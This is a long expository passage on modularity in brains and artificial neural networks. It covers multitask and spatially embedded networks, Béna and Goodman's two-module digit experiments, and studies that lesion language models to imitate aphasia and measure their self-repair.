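Damage to connectors also affects a wider range of mental abilities. The University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* describes a study of 30 patients by David Warren and colleagues. The researchers predicted that injuries to six locations linked to several brain systems would do more harm than injuries to two locations that merely had many connections. The 19 patients with damage to the six locations had significant impairments in nine major areas of cognition, while the other 11 had narrower problems. The researchers argue that counting connections can misidentify hubs, because a region may have many connections just because it belongs to a large network.

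These results weaken the assumption, made in many lesion studies, that undamaged tissue works as it did before the injury. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* found widespread dysfunction in one patient with an injury on one side of the brain, and treats this as evidence against discrete modules. That conclusion goes too far, because a modular network can fail widely if it loses a node that connects its modules.

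### Communities and functions

According to Siegel (2018), networks found from correlated activity correspond to the brain's functional domains. The visual community and the groups for movement and hearing support this view. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that modules in a brain graph do not directly show which mental processes are separate. Regions that do different jobs may be active together because they exchange information.

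The communities that He and colleagues found only partly match the brain's functions. All 14 regions of the visual community contribute to sight, but they include parts of two different pathways, one for identifying objects and one for locating them. Language has no community of its own. The fold that contains Broca's area belongs to the attention community, and the middle of the temporal lobe, where Fedorenko finds language areas, belongs mostly to the default community.

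The way the graph was built probably explains why language is missing. Each of the 90 regions is large enough to mix language tissue with neighbouring tissue, and He and colleagues pooled the correlations of all their participants. Chen and colleagues found that community boundaries vary between people, especially in the lower frontal and upper temporal cortex, close to the language areas. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* analysed individuals in finer detail and found that the frontal and temporal language areas did form a single network.

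## Controlled experiments on small artificial networks

Researchers can retrain a small artificial network hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time, such as the wiring, the task or the number of units. They can't do this with a brain because they can't grow the same one twice. *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (Rovný, Akarca and colleagues, 2024) describes deep learning models as a "sandbox for systematically testing causality".

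Early experiments concerned the brain's separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn divided the hidden units between the two tasks by hand, and the division helped. In 1992, Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan instead trained networks with a bias towards short connections, and these networks tended to split a task into subtasks on their own. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* cites later work in which separate pathways for identity and location helped when an image contained several objects. It also points out that specialisation can develop inside a single pathway.

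### Twenty tasks in one network

Guangyu Robert Yang wanted to know why the brain has several areas. According to the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), his starting intuition was that a brain needs specialised areas because it has many tasks to do. With Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues at New York University, he trained networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. The tasks included responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, comparing two stimuli, and remembering one during a delay. The networks were recurrent, meaning their units feed back into one another and can hold information over time. Most had 256 units, and an extra input specified which task to do.

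After training networks on all the tasks together, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied between the stimuli of each task, because a unit that responds identically to every stimulus provides no information about them. In one network they examined closely, the units fell into about 15 clusters, and units in the same cluster were active mainly in the same few tasks. Ablating one cluster mostly impaired the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another cluster served both comparison and memory tasks, so the clusters seem to have specialised in steps that several tasks share.

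Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with every combination of five design choices. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output, mattered most.

| Activation function | Can the output be negative? | Does it level off for large inputs? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, ReLU | No | No | More than five clusters in over 80% of networks |
| Rectified tanh | No | Yes | The minimum of two clusters in about 80% of networks with either kind of tanh |
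| Tanh | Yes | Yes | As for rectified tanh |

The difference corresponds to whether the output levels off, not whether it can be negative, and the researchers could not explain it. The simpler kind of recurrent network never learned all 20 tasks with either kind of tanh, so the tanh results come only from a more elaborate kind. With the other two functions, the kind of network made little difference to the number of clusters.

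A network can handle its tasks differently even if it has no clusters. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found separate subspaces for two tasks in tanh networks whose individual units showed no such separation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks largely shared a subspace, while the fifth, which made distinctive demands on memory, had a nearly separate one.

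When Yang and colleagues instead taught the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, more units took part in several tasks, and the networks more closely resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Laboratory animals also usually learn tasks in sequence, so the clusters from mixed training may be a poor guide to their brains. However, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes each recorded neuron in two cortical areas by its responses in 16 combinations of trial type and moment, and in both areas the neurons were distributed very differently from a random mixture.

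### Faces and objects

People have a separate system for recognising faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and two colleagues tested whether such a system could arise simply because it is a good way to recognise things. Networks trained only on objects did poorly at recognising faces, and vice versa, so the features useful for one task are evidently not enough for the other.

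The researchers then trained networks on both tasks, and the networks developed separate systems for faces and objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the two tasks shared the early stages and separated in the later ones, much as in the brain. Other visual categories also separated, though to varying degrees.

Kanwisher concludes that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment gives good evidence that a network with no built-in division between faces and objects can acquire such a system. It is weaker evidence that recognition in general leads to a face system, because the researchers chose face recognition as one of the two training tasks, so the training already separated faces from objects.

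*A tale of two lexica* applies the same reasoning to language. It argues that the brain may store words in two places because one pathway maps speech sounds onto movements and another maps them onto meanings, and these tasks favour different features.

Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, built a vision network with parallel streams but did not assign their functions. The network started with random weights, and after training, most versions handled colour and shape in different streams. Deleting the colour stream impaired recognition of animate things, while deleting the shape stream impaired recognition of both animate and inanimate things. This is not a double dissociation, because neither deletion impaired recognition of only inanimate things.

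### Two modules and two digits

Unlike the experiments above, Béna and Goodman's varied structural modularity step by step to see whether functional modularity followed. They used two recurrent modules of 25 units each. Every unit connects to all the units in its own module, and the experimenter sets p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that are active.

Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit if one is even and the other is odd. Each module can therefore recognise its own digit alone and needs only the other digit's parity. This task should strongly favour a division of labour. Modules of 25 units are large enough to learn the task but have little capacity to spare.

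The value of p determines Q. If each module has n units, it has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the modules. The total is 2n² + 2pn², or 2n²(1 + p), so the share of connections inside modules is 1/(1 + p).

Next comes the share expected by chance. Each module has half of the points where connections start and half of the points where they end. If the ends were rejoined at random, a connection would start and end in the first module with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same goes for the second. Chance therefore puts half the connections inside modules, which gives

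Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules. Setting Q to 0.4 gives 1 − p = 0.8(1 + p), so p = 1/9. Researchers would call a network with this Q very modular, but one in nine of its cross-connections can still be active.

| Q | Share of cross-connections active | Connections in each direction, out of 625 |
|---|---|---|
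| 0 | All | 625 |
| 0.17 | 1 in 2 | About 312 |
| 0.40 | 1 in 9 | About 69 |
| 0.49 | 1 in 99 | About 6 |
| 0.498 | 1 in 625 | 1 |

### Three ways to measure specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, after freezing the trained network so that the measurement could not change it:

- For probing, they trained a second network to identify a digit from the activity of one module. A specialised module allows the probe to identify its own digit but not the other.
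- For ablation, they trained one readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced a module. If the module is specialised, the readout gets much worse at one digit and not at the other.
- For correlation, they kept one digit the same, changed the other and compared the module's activity before and after. A module specialised in the first digit should hardly react.

They convert each result into a score on which 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe of the first module identifies its own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the scores are (0.91 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.9 and (0.28 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is the module's specialisation. If the second module has the opposite pattern, its value is −0.7, and the network's overall specialisation is half the distance between the two values,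 or 0.7. If both modules specialise equally in the same digit, the overall score is 0, because they are not dividing the work.

A probe can easily give a false impression of specialisation. In an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that a readout trained on a module's full activity could recognise digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random. The activity still contained much of the original image, so the readout could do the recognition itself. Béna and Goodman therefore added a layer of only five units between the module and the readout. This layer could carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

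### Weak specialisation at high Q

On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when Q approached its maximum. The 2021 version used modules of 100 units and some different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only after Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1 in 100 cross-connections remained.

The scale of Q makes the rise look more sudden than it is. Reducing the cross-connections in each direction from 625 to 69 raises Q from 0 to 0.40, while reducing them from 69 to 1 raises it by less than 0.1. The relationship was easier to see when Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale. They also acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity. But brain researchers commonly use it, and they can't infer functional modularity from a moderately high value.

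The exact threshold probably depends on the task, and might be different for one that needed more communication between modules. In this task, the modules need to exchange only one bit, and even a few connections can carry much more than that. Béna and Goodman suggested in 2021 that this might be why specialisation required such extreme sparsity.

However, restricting communication between modules doesn't always help. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* used networks with several modules to study how brain areas share a decision about categories. When the rules on which units could communicate across modules were too strict, a single module sometimes did the whole task, so the networks were "modular in structure but not in function". The most successful design had sparser connections between modules than within them, and allowed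 inhibitory connections only within a module. Béna and Goodman's result probably differs because each module in their network receives only one of the digits, so neither can do the task alone.

There is some evidence that the main result extends to more realistic data. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained networks to classify photographs into 100 categories. They report that a penalty concentrating weights inside predefined groups reduced accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles. Making the groups compete for each image worked better, and related categories went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

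### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman next varied the relationship between the two digits. When the digits were often the same, specialisation disappeared, because a module could often predict one digit from the other. Real environments contain many such relationships. For example, a horse is more likely than a car to appear against a green background, so identifying the object and identifying the background are not fully separate problems.

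Specialisation was stronger when each module received letters from a different set. Learning to recognise one set of letters helps less with another set, so a module gains less from learning both. This fits the view that modularity results from interference between tasks.

The number of units and connections also affected specialisation, and which mattered more depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker overall and depended mainly on module size. Modules specialised when they were too small to recognise both digits on their own. Modules with spare capacity could each learn the whole task, and nothing in the training discouraged this duplication.

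The modules also specialised more when they shared a readout than when they had separate readouts that competed to decide the answer. With separate readouts, one module often determined every answer while the other supplied information. The module determining the answer needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman accept that these are arguably specialised roles, and that their measures miss this division of labour. A low score therefore shows only that the modules did not divide the task by digit.

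### Specialisation that changes over time

The networks process each pair of images over several time steps, so Béna and Goodman could measure specialisation at each step. With unchanging images and many cross-connections, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed about the same. All the information was available from the start, so further communication added little.

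The researchers then added fresh noise to the images at every step, which gave the modules new evidence to share. In densely connected networks, specialisation kept falling. In a third version, both images started as pure noise and the digits appeared at random times. When only the first digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it. Once the second appeared, each module began to specialise in its own digit, and then specialisation declined again.

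The same module can be specialised at one moment and not at the next, with no change in its weights. If brain areas behave similarly, a method as slow as fMRI would combine these phases into one signal. An area that handles one kind of information first and receives another kind a few tenths of a second later might look as if it had handled both from the start. The toy experiment can't show how often this happens in brains, since its steps don't correspond to any fixed length of time.

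### Training with a cost for distance

Béna and Goodman chose where the modules were in all of their networks. Other experiments test whether modules form during training when the training penalizes connections, as they did in simulated evolution.

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues did this in 2023 with spatially embedded recurrent networks. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), they applied physical constraints to a very simplified model of the brain, which went on to develop some key characteristics of human brains. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) describes the method. Each unit has a position in a three-dimensional space, and the quantity that training tries to reduce includes the cost of the wiring as well as the errors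 on the task. In its simplest form this is

task error + γ Σ |w| × d,

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and γ sets the importance of wiring. A weight of 0.5 between units four steps apart costs as much as a weight of 2 between neighbours. Training can therefore save most by weakening long connections that contribute little to the task. Other versions also penalise features of how signals can travel through the whole network.

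Béna and Goodman agree that networks trained in this way, or by brain-inspired modular training, become modular.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) helps to separate the effect of penalising distance from that of penalising weights in general. In networks with a distance penalty, modularity kept rising as the penalty became stronger. In networks whose penalty ignored distance, modularity also rose at first, but peaked before the penalty reached its maximum. A general pressure towards fewer or weaker connections can therefore produce some modularity, and a distance penalty can increase it further.

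Modular wiring may have little value in a network that doesn't need to save wire. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) imposed modular wiring on the recurrent connections of networks with no wiring budget, keeping the number of connections the same. It also tested small-world wiring, which combines local clusters with a few long shortcuts. Neither pattern changed performance. The study's explanation is that these patterns are efficient ways to save wire, which doesn't benefit a network without a wiring budget.

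Recent experiments use the shape of the brain instead of an arbitrary grid. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded networks predicted activity measured with fMRI, and only when their regions were arranged as in the brain. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs integration cortex wide neuroscience data*, placed units on the surface of the cortex and delivered stimuli only to the primary sensory areas. The results suggest that wiring constraints, together with gradual differences between neurons, may produce cortex-wide networks for cognitive tasks. A penalty on distance therefore does not necessarily confine each function to one place, because an area that has to combine sight and hearing still needs some long connections, however large the penalty.

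These studies are good evidence that a wiring cost can produce structural modularity under gradient descent as well as under evolution. They provide less evidence that the resulting modules have different functions. Béna and Goodman's experiment is a reason to test this separately for every such network, for example by ablating its modules one at a time.

### What toy networks can establish

Béna and Goodman's networks are small, but they refute the general claim that densely connected modules must have separate functions, because one counterexample is enough. This matters for brain graphs, whose modularity scores (Q) are often no closer to the maximum than those of these networks. The highest possible Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.8 for five groups and 0.5 for two. He and colleagues' score of 0.66 for five brain communities is therefore about 83% of the maximum, and a Q of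 0.4 for two modules is 80%. The comparison is rough because the edges in He and colleagues' graph were correlations in activity and the communities differed in size.

Toy networks can also show that a cause is sufficient. Dobs and colleagues' networks developed a face system without starting with one, so the existence of a face system in adults is not evidence that it is innate. But a cause that is sufficient in a network may not be the actual cause in the brain. Training on several tasks, shortages of units and separate inputs can all lead to specialisation, and the brain has all of these. To distinguish between these causes, researchers need predictions that differ, such as where specialised areas should be or how they should change if an animal learns tasks in a different order.

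Negative results are harder to interpret. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their networks may be too small and their tasks too easy for specialisation to emerge. They also looked for it only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed a function spread across parts of both.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that language and several kinds of reasoning depend on largely different units in large language models, which have billions of weights and no penalty for using them. They conclude that functional specialisation can arise without the need to save energy that brains face.

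This is consistent with the toy experiments. Grammar and arithmetic differ far more than two handwritten digits do, and Béna and Goodman found that specialisation was stronger when the inputs had less in common. Whether capacity is scarce also depends on how much a network has to learn, so even a very large model may have too little when its training data cover most of what people write about. Researchers could test this explanation by training language models of several sizes on the same text. If scarce capacity is the cause, the smaller models should divide their units more sharply between tasks, provided they are large enough to learn the tasks.

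## Damaging language models to imitate aphasia

Cognitive scientists damaged artificial networks to imitate brain injuries decades before large language models existed. Their results weakened a standard argument for modules, because a network could lose one ability and keep another without having a module for either. More recent studies apply the same method to language models and compare the output with the speech of people who have aphasia.

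### Double dissociations without separate modules

The early work concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may read "forest" aloud as "tree". In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a small network that took in a word's letters and produced its meaning, represented as a set of features. When they damaged the network, it made errors like those of some patients. Guest counts this among the first uses of a method whose strength is showing how damage might cause a deficit.

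The errors came from attractors, stable patterns of activity that a network settles into from similar starting patterns. In the intact network, a slightly wrong version of the meaning of "forest" drifts to the correct one. Damage can shift the starting pattern so far that the network settles on the neighbouring meaning, "tree". In 1993, David Plaut and Shallice listed attractors among four properties that let networks reproduce the disorder. The others were spellings and meanings each represented across many units, learning by gradient descent, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones.

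Many people with deep dyslexia read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", but at least one patient showed the reverse. Neuropsychologists would usually infer from this double dissociation that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both patterns by damaging a network that had no separate component for either kind, which showed that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules.

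*Commentary on Thomas* describes a network with feed-forward connections, which carried information from letters to meaning, and recurrent connections, which cleaned up the meaning. Concrete words had more features, so they relied more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

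As a made-up example, suppose the network needs 7 points of support to read a word. Concrete words get 4 points from the feed-forward connections and 8 from the recurrent ones, while abstract words get 8 and 4.

| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 8 = 12, correct | 8 + 4 = 12, correct |
| Three quarters of feed-forward support lost | 1 + 8 = 9, correct | 2 + 4 = 6, wrong |
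| Three quarters of recurrent support lost | 4 + 2 = 6, wrong | 8 + 1 = 9, correct |

Every word uses both sets of connections. The double dissociation correctly indicates that the two sets differ, but calling one of them the "abstract word module" would misdescribe what it does. The result also depends on Plaut and Shallice's assumption, built into their earlier network, that abstract words have fewer features.

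Chance can produce double dissociations too. Plaut found that random lesions of the same size to the same set of connections could have opposite effects, depending on which connections in the set they destroyed. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one route and one mechanism, in which the apparent dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. Retesting would expose dissociations caused by random error in the test scores, but not these, because each lesion really did harm one ability more than the other.

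Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits. A single dissociation can sometimes be informative. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and certain connectionist models of reading have difficulty reproducing this.

Some modellers still maintain that valid double dissociations do not arise in fully distributed networks, where every part does the same kind of work. Plaut's network was not of this type, since its two sets of connections had different jobs. It may therefore often be sound to infer some division of labour from a double dissociation, but a division of labour does not imply modules that match the researcher's tests.

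### Four ways to damage a language model

Recent studies differ widely in design. *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models* (Wang and Li, 2025) damaged a Chinese model that processes both pictures and text. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional model, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. Roll and colleagues damaged five small models from three families. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried to match individual patients.

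| Study | Model | Part damaged | Severity | Test | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | VisualCLA, 32 layers | A layer, an attention head, or selected weights | All of the layer or head, or 1% of a submodule's weights | Describing a picture | 51 patients, 43 healthy people |
| Wang and colleagues | OLMoE and OLMo | Experts, or feed-forward units | 0.5% to 2% of them | Text items from a clinical aphasia test | 376 samples of patients' speech, used to choose the targets |
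| Roll and colleagues | Five models with about 1 billion weights | One weight matrix in one layer | 25% to 100% of its weights set to zero | 20 prompts | 6,000 responses |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6, 40 layers | 10% to 100% of the dimensions of one layer | Random noise of ten strengths | Naming pictures | 278 patients |

In these studies, a layer is a whole transformer block. Wang and colleagues and Roll and colleagues both took their speech samples from AphasiaBank, a shared collection of recordings and transcripts.

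### Is Wernicke's aphasia easier to imitate than Broca's?

Wang and Li asked their model and their patients to describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a standard clinical drawing. They scored how closely the model's words and meanings matched the patients' descriptions. When they disabled a single layer, the model's output was most similar to the descriptions from patients with Wernicke's aphasia. Word overlap averaged 0.09 for Wernicke's aphasia, 0.08 for global aphasia (a severe loss of all language abilities) and 0.06 for Broca's aphasia.

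These differences are small compared with the spread of 0.05 in the Wernicke's score alone, but their direction is plausible. Language models learn mainly from complete sentences, so a damaged model that still writes fluently but gets the content wrong will sound more like a person with Wernicke's aphasia than like someone who speaks in halting fragments.

Wang and Li then looked for smaller targets. They trained the model further on healthy people's descriptions and noted which weights this training affected most. In each of the 224 submodules in the model's text layers, they disrupted the most affected 1% of weights. The output resembled Broca's aphasia for 16 submodules, Wernicke's for 5 and global aphasia for 3.

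The researchers took the larger number to mean that Broca's aphasia is harder to reproduce because it required more damage. That follows only if all 16 submodules had to be damaged at once. If damage to any one of them was enough, the larger number suggests that Broca's aphasia is easier to reproduce, since there were more ways to produce Broca-like output. The "global" cases were also doubtful, because the model produced random symbols, and Wang and Li suspect that they had destroyed its ability to encode Chinese characters. The abstract of a longer preprint, *Emergent modularity in large language models*, adds that conduction aphasia was relatively easy to simulate, while anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words, was harder.

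Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to choose which parts of each model to damage. They trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples of Wernicke's aphasia. They then ranked the experts or feed-forward units by how much each contributed to that training, and damaged the highest-ranked ones in the original model. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so 2% is about 20 experts.

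The researchers gave the damaged models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which is scored out of 100. Scores fell as the damage increased, and fell further than when the researchers damaged the same number of randomly chosen components. In OLMo, damaging the "Broca" units soon had nearly the same effect as damaging the "Wernicke" units. In OLMoE, the effects diverged, and damaging the "Wernicke" experts lowered scores more.

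When asked how it was today, OLMoE with damaged "Broca" experts replied only "Yes". OLMo with damaged "Wernicke" units replied, "You are not an AI model." A few such answers suggest a double dissociation between production and comprehension, but a total score can't establish one.

The comparison with random damage is also less demanding than it looks, because components that contribute a lot to learning any kind of speech will rank highly, and damaging them will do more harm than damaging random ones. A stricter control would target the components that contribute most to learning healthy speech. Scoring below the clinical cut-off for aphasia, 93.8, adds little evidence because the undamaged models scored only between 93.97 and 94.82.

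The contrast between OLMoE and OLMo is better evidence about structure. The experts linked to each aphasia also showed more distinct patterns on a grammar test than the corresponding units in OLMo. But Wang and colleagues note that the apparent separation of experts may partly reflect how the router distributes text among them.

### Comparing symptoms directly

Roll and colleagues damaged every kind of weight matrix across all the layers, rather than choosing targets for their resemblance to a type of aphasia. This gave 2,528 different lesions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms and scored the AphasiaBank responses in the same way. Those responses were divided equally among five types of aphasia and a control group.

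| Symptom | AphasiaBank responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck repeating something | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The models and the patients clearly have different symptoms, but the damage is not the main cause of every difference. In longer texts, the average rate of the symptom group that includes repetition and wandering off topic was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in undamaged ones. The models always picked the most probable next word, which often traps small models in loops. When the researchers made one model choose words partly at random and penalised repetition, the loops disappeared even after damage to its feed-forward part.

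How symptoms combine is more informative. In a subset of texts that speech-language pathologists labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classic type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. This may be partly because many of the models' lesions were mild and caused few symptoms that could combine.

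Roll and colleagues did find some resemblances to aphasia, but only one held up after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Damaging the attention part's "key" matrices, which help determine which earlier words the model attends to, produced a profile similar to that of anomic aphasia. However, the healthy control group's profile was almost as similar to the damaged model's (0.70, compared with 0.81 for anomic aphasia), so the match is not specific to the disorder.

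They conclude that the types of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and are not an inevitable result of disrupting any system that uses language. The results support this, though the models also differ from patients in ways unrelated to internal organisation. For instance, they produce text rather than speech, so they don't need to control the movements of a mouth.

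### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues gave their model and patients the much narrower task of naming drawings of objects. Of 175 pictures, they used the 158 that the undamaged model named correctly. Each answer fell into one of seven categories, including correct, no response, a related word ("moth" for "butterfly"), a sound-alike word ("buttercup") and an invented word ("flitterfly").

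The researchers damaged one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by random factors. A typical change was larger than the weight itself. They ran each of 4,000 combinations of layer, share of dimensions and noise strength 50 times with different random choices. For each patient, they searched these 200,000 runs for the closest match. A category counted as matching if the model and the patient differed by no more than would be expected when a patient takes the test twice.

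The best run matched at least six categories for 97.8% of patients and all seven for 79.5%, but a search this large can find close matches by chance. The more informative test used only five randomly drawn settings per patient. At least one matched six or more categories for 35% of patients, compared with 26% for artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each kind of error but scrambled which errors occurred together. With a threshold of five categories, the real settings did no better than the artificial profiles.

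Most of the 97.8% could come from the size of the search. If every patient were equally easy to match, a 26% success rate in five draws would mean about 6% per draw, and 100 draws of artificial profiles would match more than 99% of patients. The actual figure would be lower because some patients are much harder to match than others. The model's modest advantage over scrambled profiles is evidence that its errors combine somewhat as patients' errors do.

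The model failed most clearly to reproduce sound-alike errors. These never exceeded about 8% of its answers, even in the most susceptible layer, but averaged 38% among patients for whom they were the main error. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model does not organise words by sound, so damage more easily produces an invented word that sounds like the target than a real one. A match on six of the seven categories can hide this failure entirely.

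### Why the studies disagree

The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Yang and colleagues asked whether some damage could reproduce a patient's errors, while Roll and colleagues asked what damage typically does. A model could easily resemble patients in a few of many thousands of settings and differ from them in most. When Yang and colleagues reduced the role of luck by taking the median of the 50 runs for each chosen setting, the share of patients with at least six matching categories fell from 97.8% to 55.8%.

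The tests also differ in how much the responses can vary. A one-word answer can be wrong in only six ways on their scale, so as damage increases, correct answers must be replaced by these types of error. When describing a scene, a model can make many more kinds of errors that no patient makes.

Noise and deletion also have different effects. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues found that noise matched at least six categories for 81% of them, compared with about 55% for either of two methods that silenced the chosen weights. Noise produced more results between a correct answer and complete failure. Many patients fall in this range, which Roll and colleagues' method of setting weights to zero may be less likely to produce.

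None of the four studies provides good evidence that a language model contains counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Yang and colleagues make no such claim. In their control, confining the noise to the dimensions that responded most during picture naming changed the matching rate by only about one percentage point, which counts against a special role for language-selective parts of the model.

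### Attention, feed-forward layers and depth

Damage can reveal a model's own divisions even if they don't match the brain's. Roll and colleagues found that damage to feed-forward parts more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention relatively more often affected fluency and word forms. Symptoms were almost equally common in both cases, with at least one in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage.

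This difference was consistent but small. Of the 35 ways to split a layer's seven matrices into groups of three and four, separating the three feed-forward matrices from the four attention matrices gave the largest difference in symptoms. But a classifier given the symptoms from one lesion identified the damaged part only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two parts seem to have overlapping but slightly different roles.

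The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing grammatical words and endings were most common after damage to the first layers, and unclear meaning was most common after damage in the first half. Errors in word forms and false starts peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70%, damage had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers, which are closer to the output, may handle the details of producing text. These peaks are tentative because some symptoms were very rare. Errors in word forms, for example, appeared in only about 0.2% of responses.

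Yang and colleagues also found early layers more vulnerable. Averaged over all noise settings, the model named 20% of pictures correctly when the damage was in the first layer and 72% when it was in the last. But related-word errors came mainly from damage to the middle and upper layers, so the two studies disagree on where a model handles meaning. Greater harm from early damage isn't evidence of specialisation, because an error in the first layer affects the input to every later layer.

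### How models compensate for damage

Larger models can be hard to damage. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights. When they deleted 25% of the weights in one kind of feed-forward matrix across several layers, the model got stuck repeating itself in 41% of responses. The corresponding damage to attention key matrices caused repetition in only 2%.

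Yang and colleagues' model was larger still, with about 13 billion weights in its language part, yet noise in a single layer could stop it from naming anything. The kind of damage probably explains the difference. A transformer adds its parts' outputs to a running total, so deleting one part leaves the other contributions in place. Noise adds wrong information to the total, which every later layer takes as input.

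Later layers can also compensate for a loss, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* when they ablated attention layers while a language model recalled facts. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly silences units and so might teach a network to compensate.

They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next word. This could account for some of the compensation, because a late layer can reduce the damage from ablation by subtracting less, without taking over the lost function. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 points to the correct word's score, and a late layer then subtracts 1.5. If ablation removes the 4 points and the late layer stops subtracting in response, the score falls by 2.5 instead of 4.

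*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 2 points directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, self-repair is the difference, 1.5 points. The study found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, on ordinary text of the kind used in training. It was usually incomplete and varied from word to word. It appeared even in last-layer heads of one model, where no later attention or feed-forward layer could have compensated. The likely cause there is the final step, which rescales the numbers before the model scores each word.

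Some self-repair may therefore be degeneracy, and some is a side effect of how the model adjusts its totals. Ablating several parts together can expose a backup, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

### States the model never met in training

Compensation can make a part look less important than it is, but ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Training adjusts each layer to the inputs it normally receives from earlier layers. An ablation may give later layers inputs unlike any of these, and the model may then fail because of the unfamiliar inputs rather than because it needs what the missing part does.

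Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 10. Setting it to 0 removes its information but also gives later layers a value they never normally receive. Setting it to its average, 9, avoids this. But averages can still produce impossible combinations. If one of two units is always 1 and the other 0, replacing both with 0.5 creates a state that never occurs. Researchers can instead copy both activations from a different input, which keeps the pair realistic but may introduce misleading information from that input.

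*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted text, replaces the attention patterns of selected attention heads with equal attention to all the text so far. The heads keep working but can no longer select particular words.

To test whether their results depended on setting the deleted weights to zero, Roll and colleagues replaced them with averages instead. Using the average of the whole matrix had similar effects, but this is a weak control because that average was so close to zero that the replacement values had only 0.2% of the overall size of the weights they replaced. Row or column averages were somewhat larger, and with these the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage matched the original much less closely.

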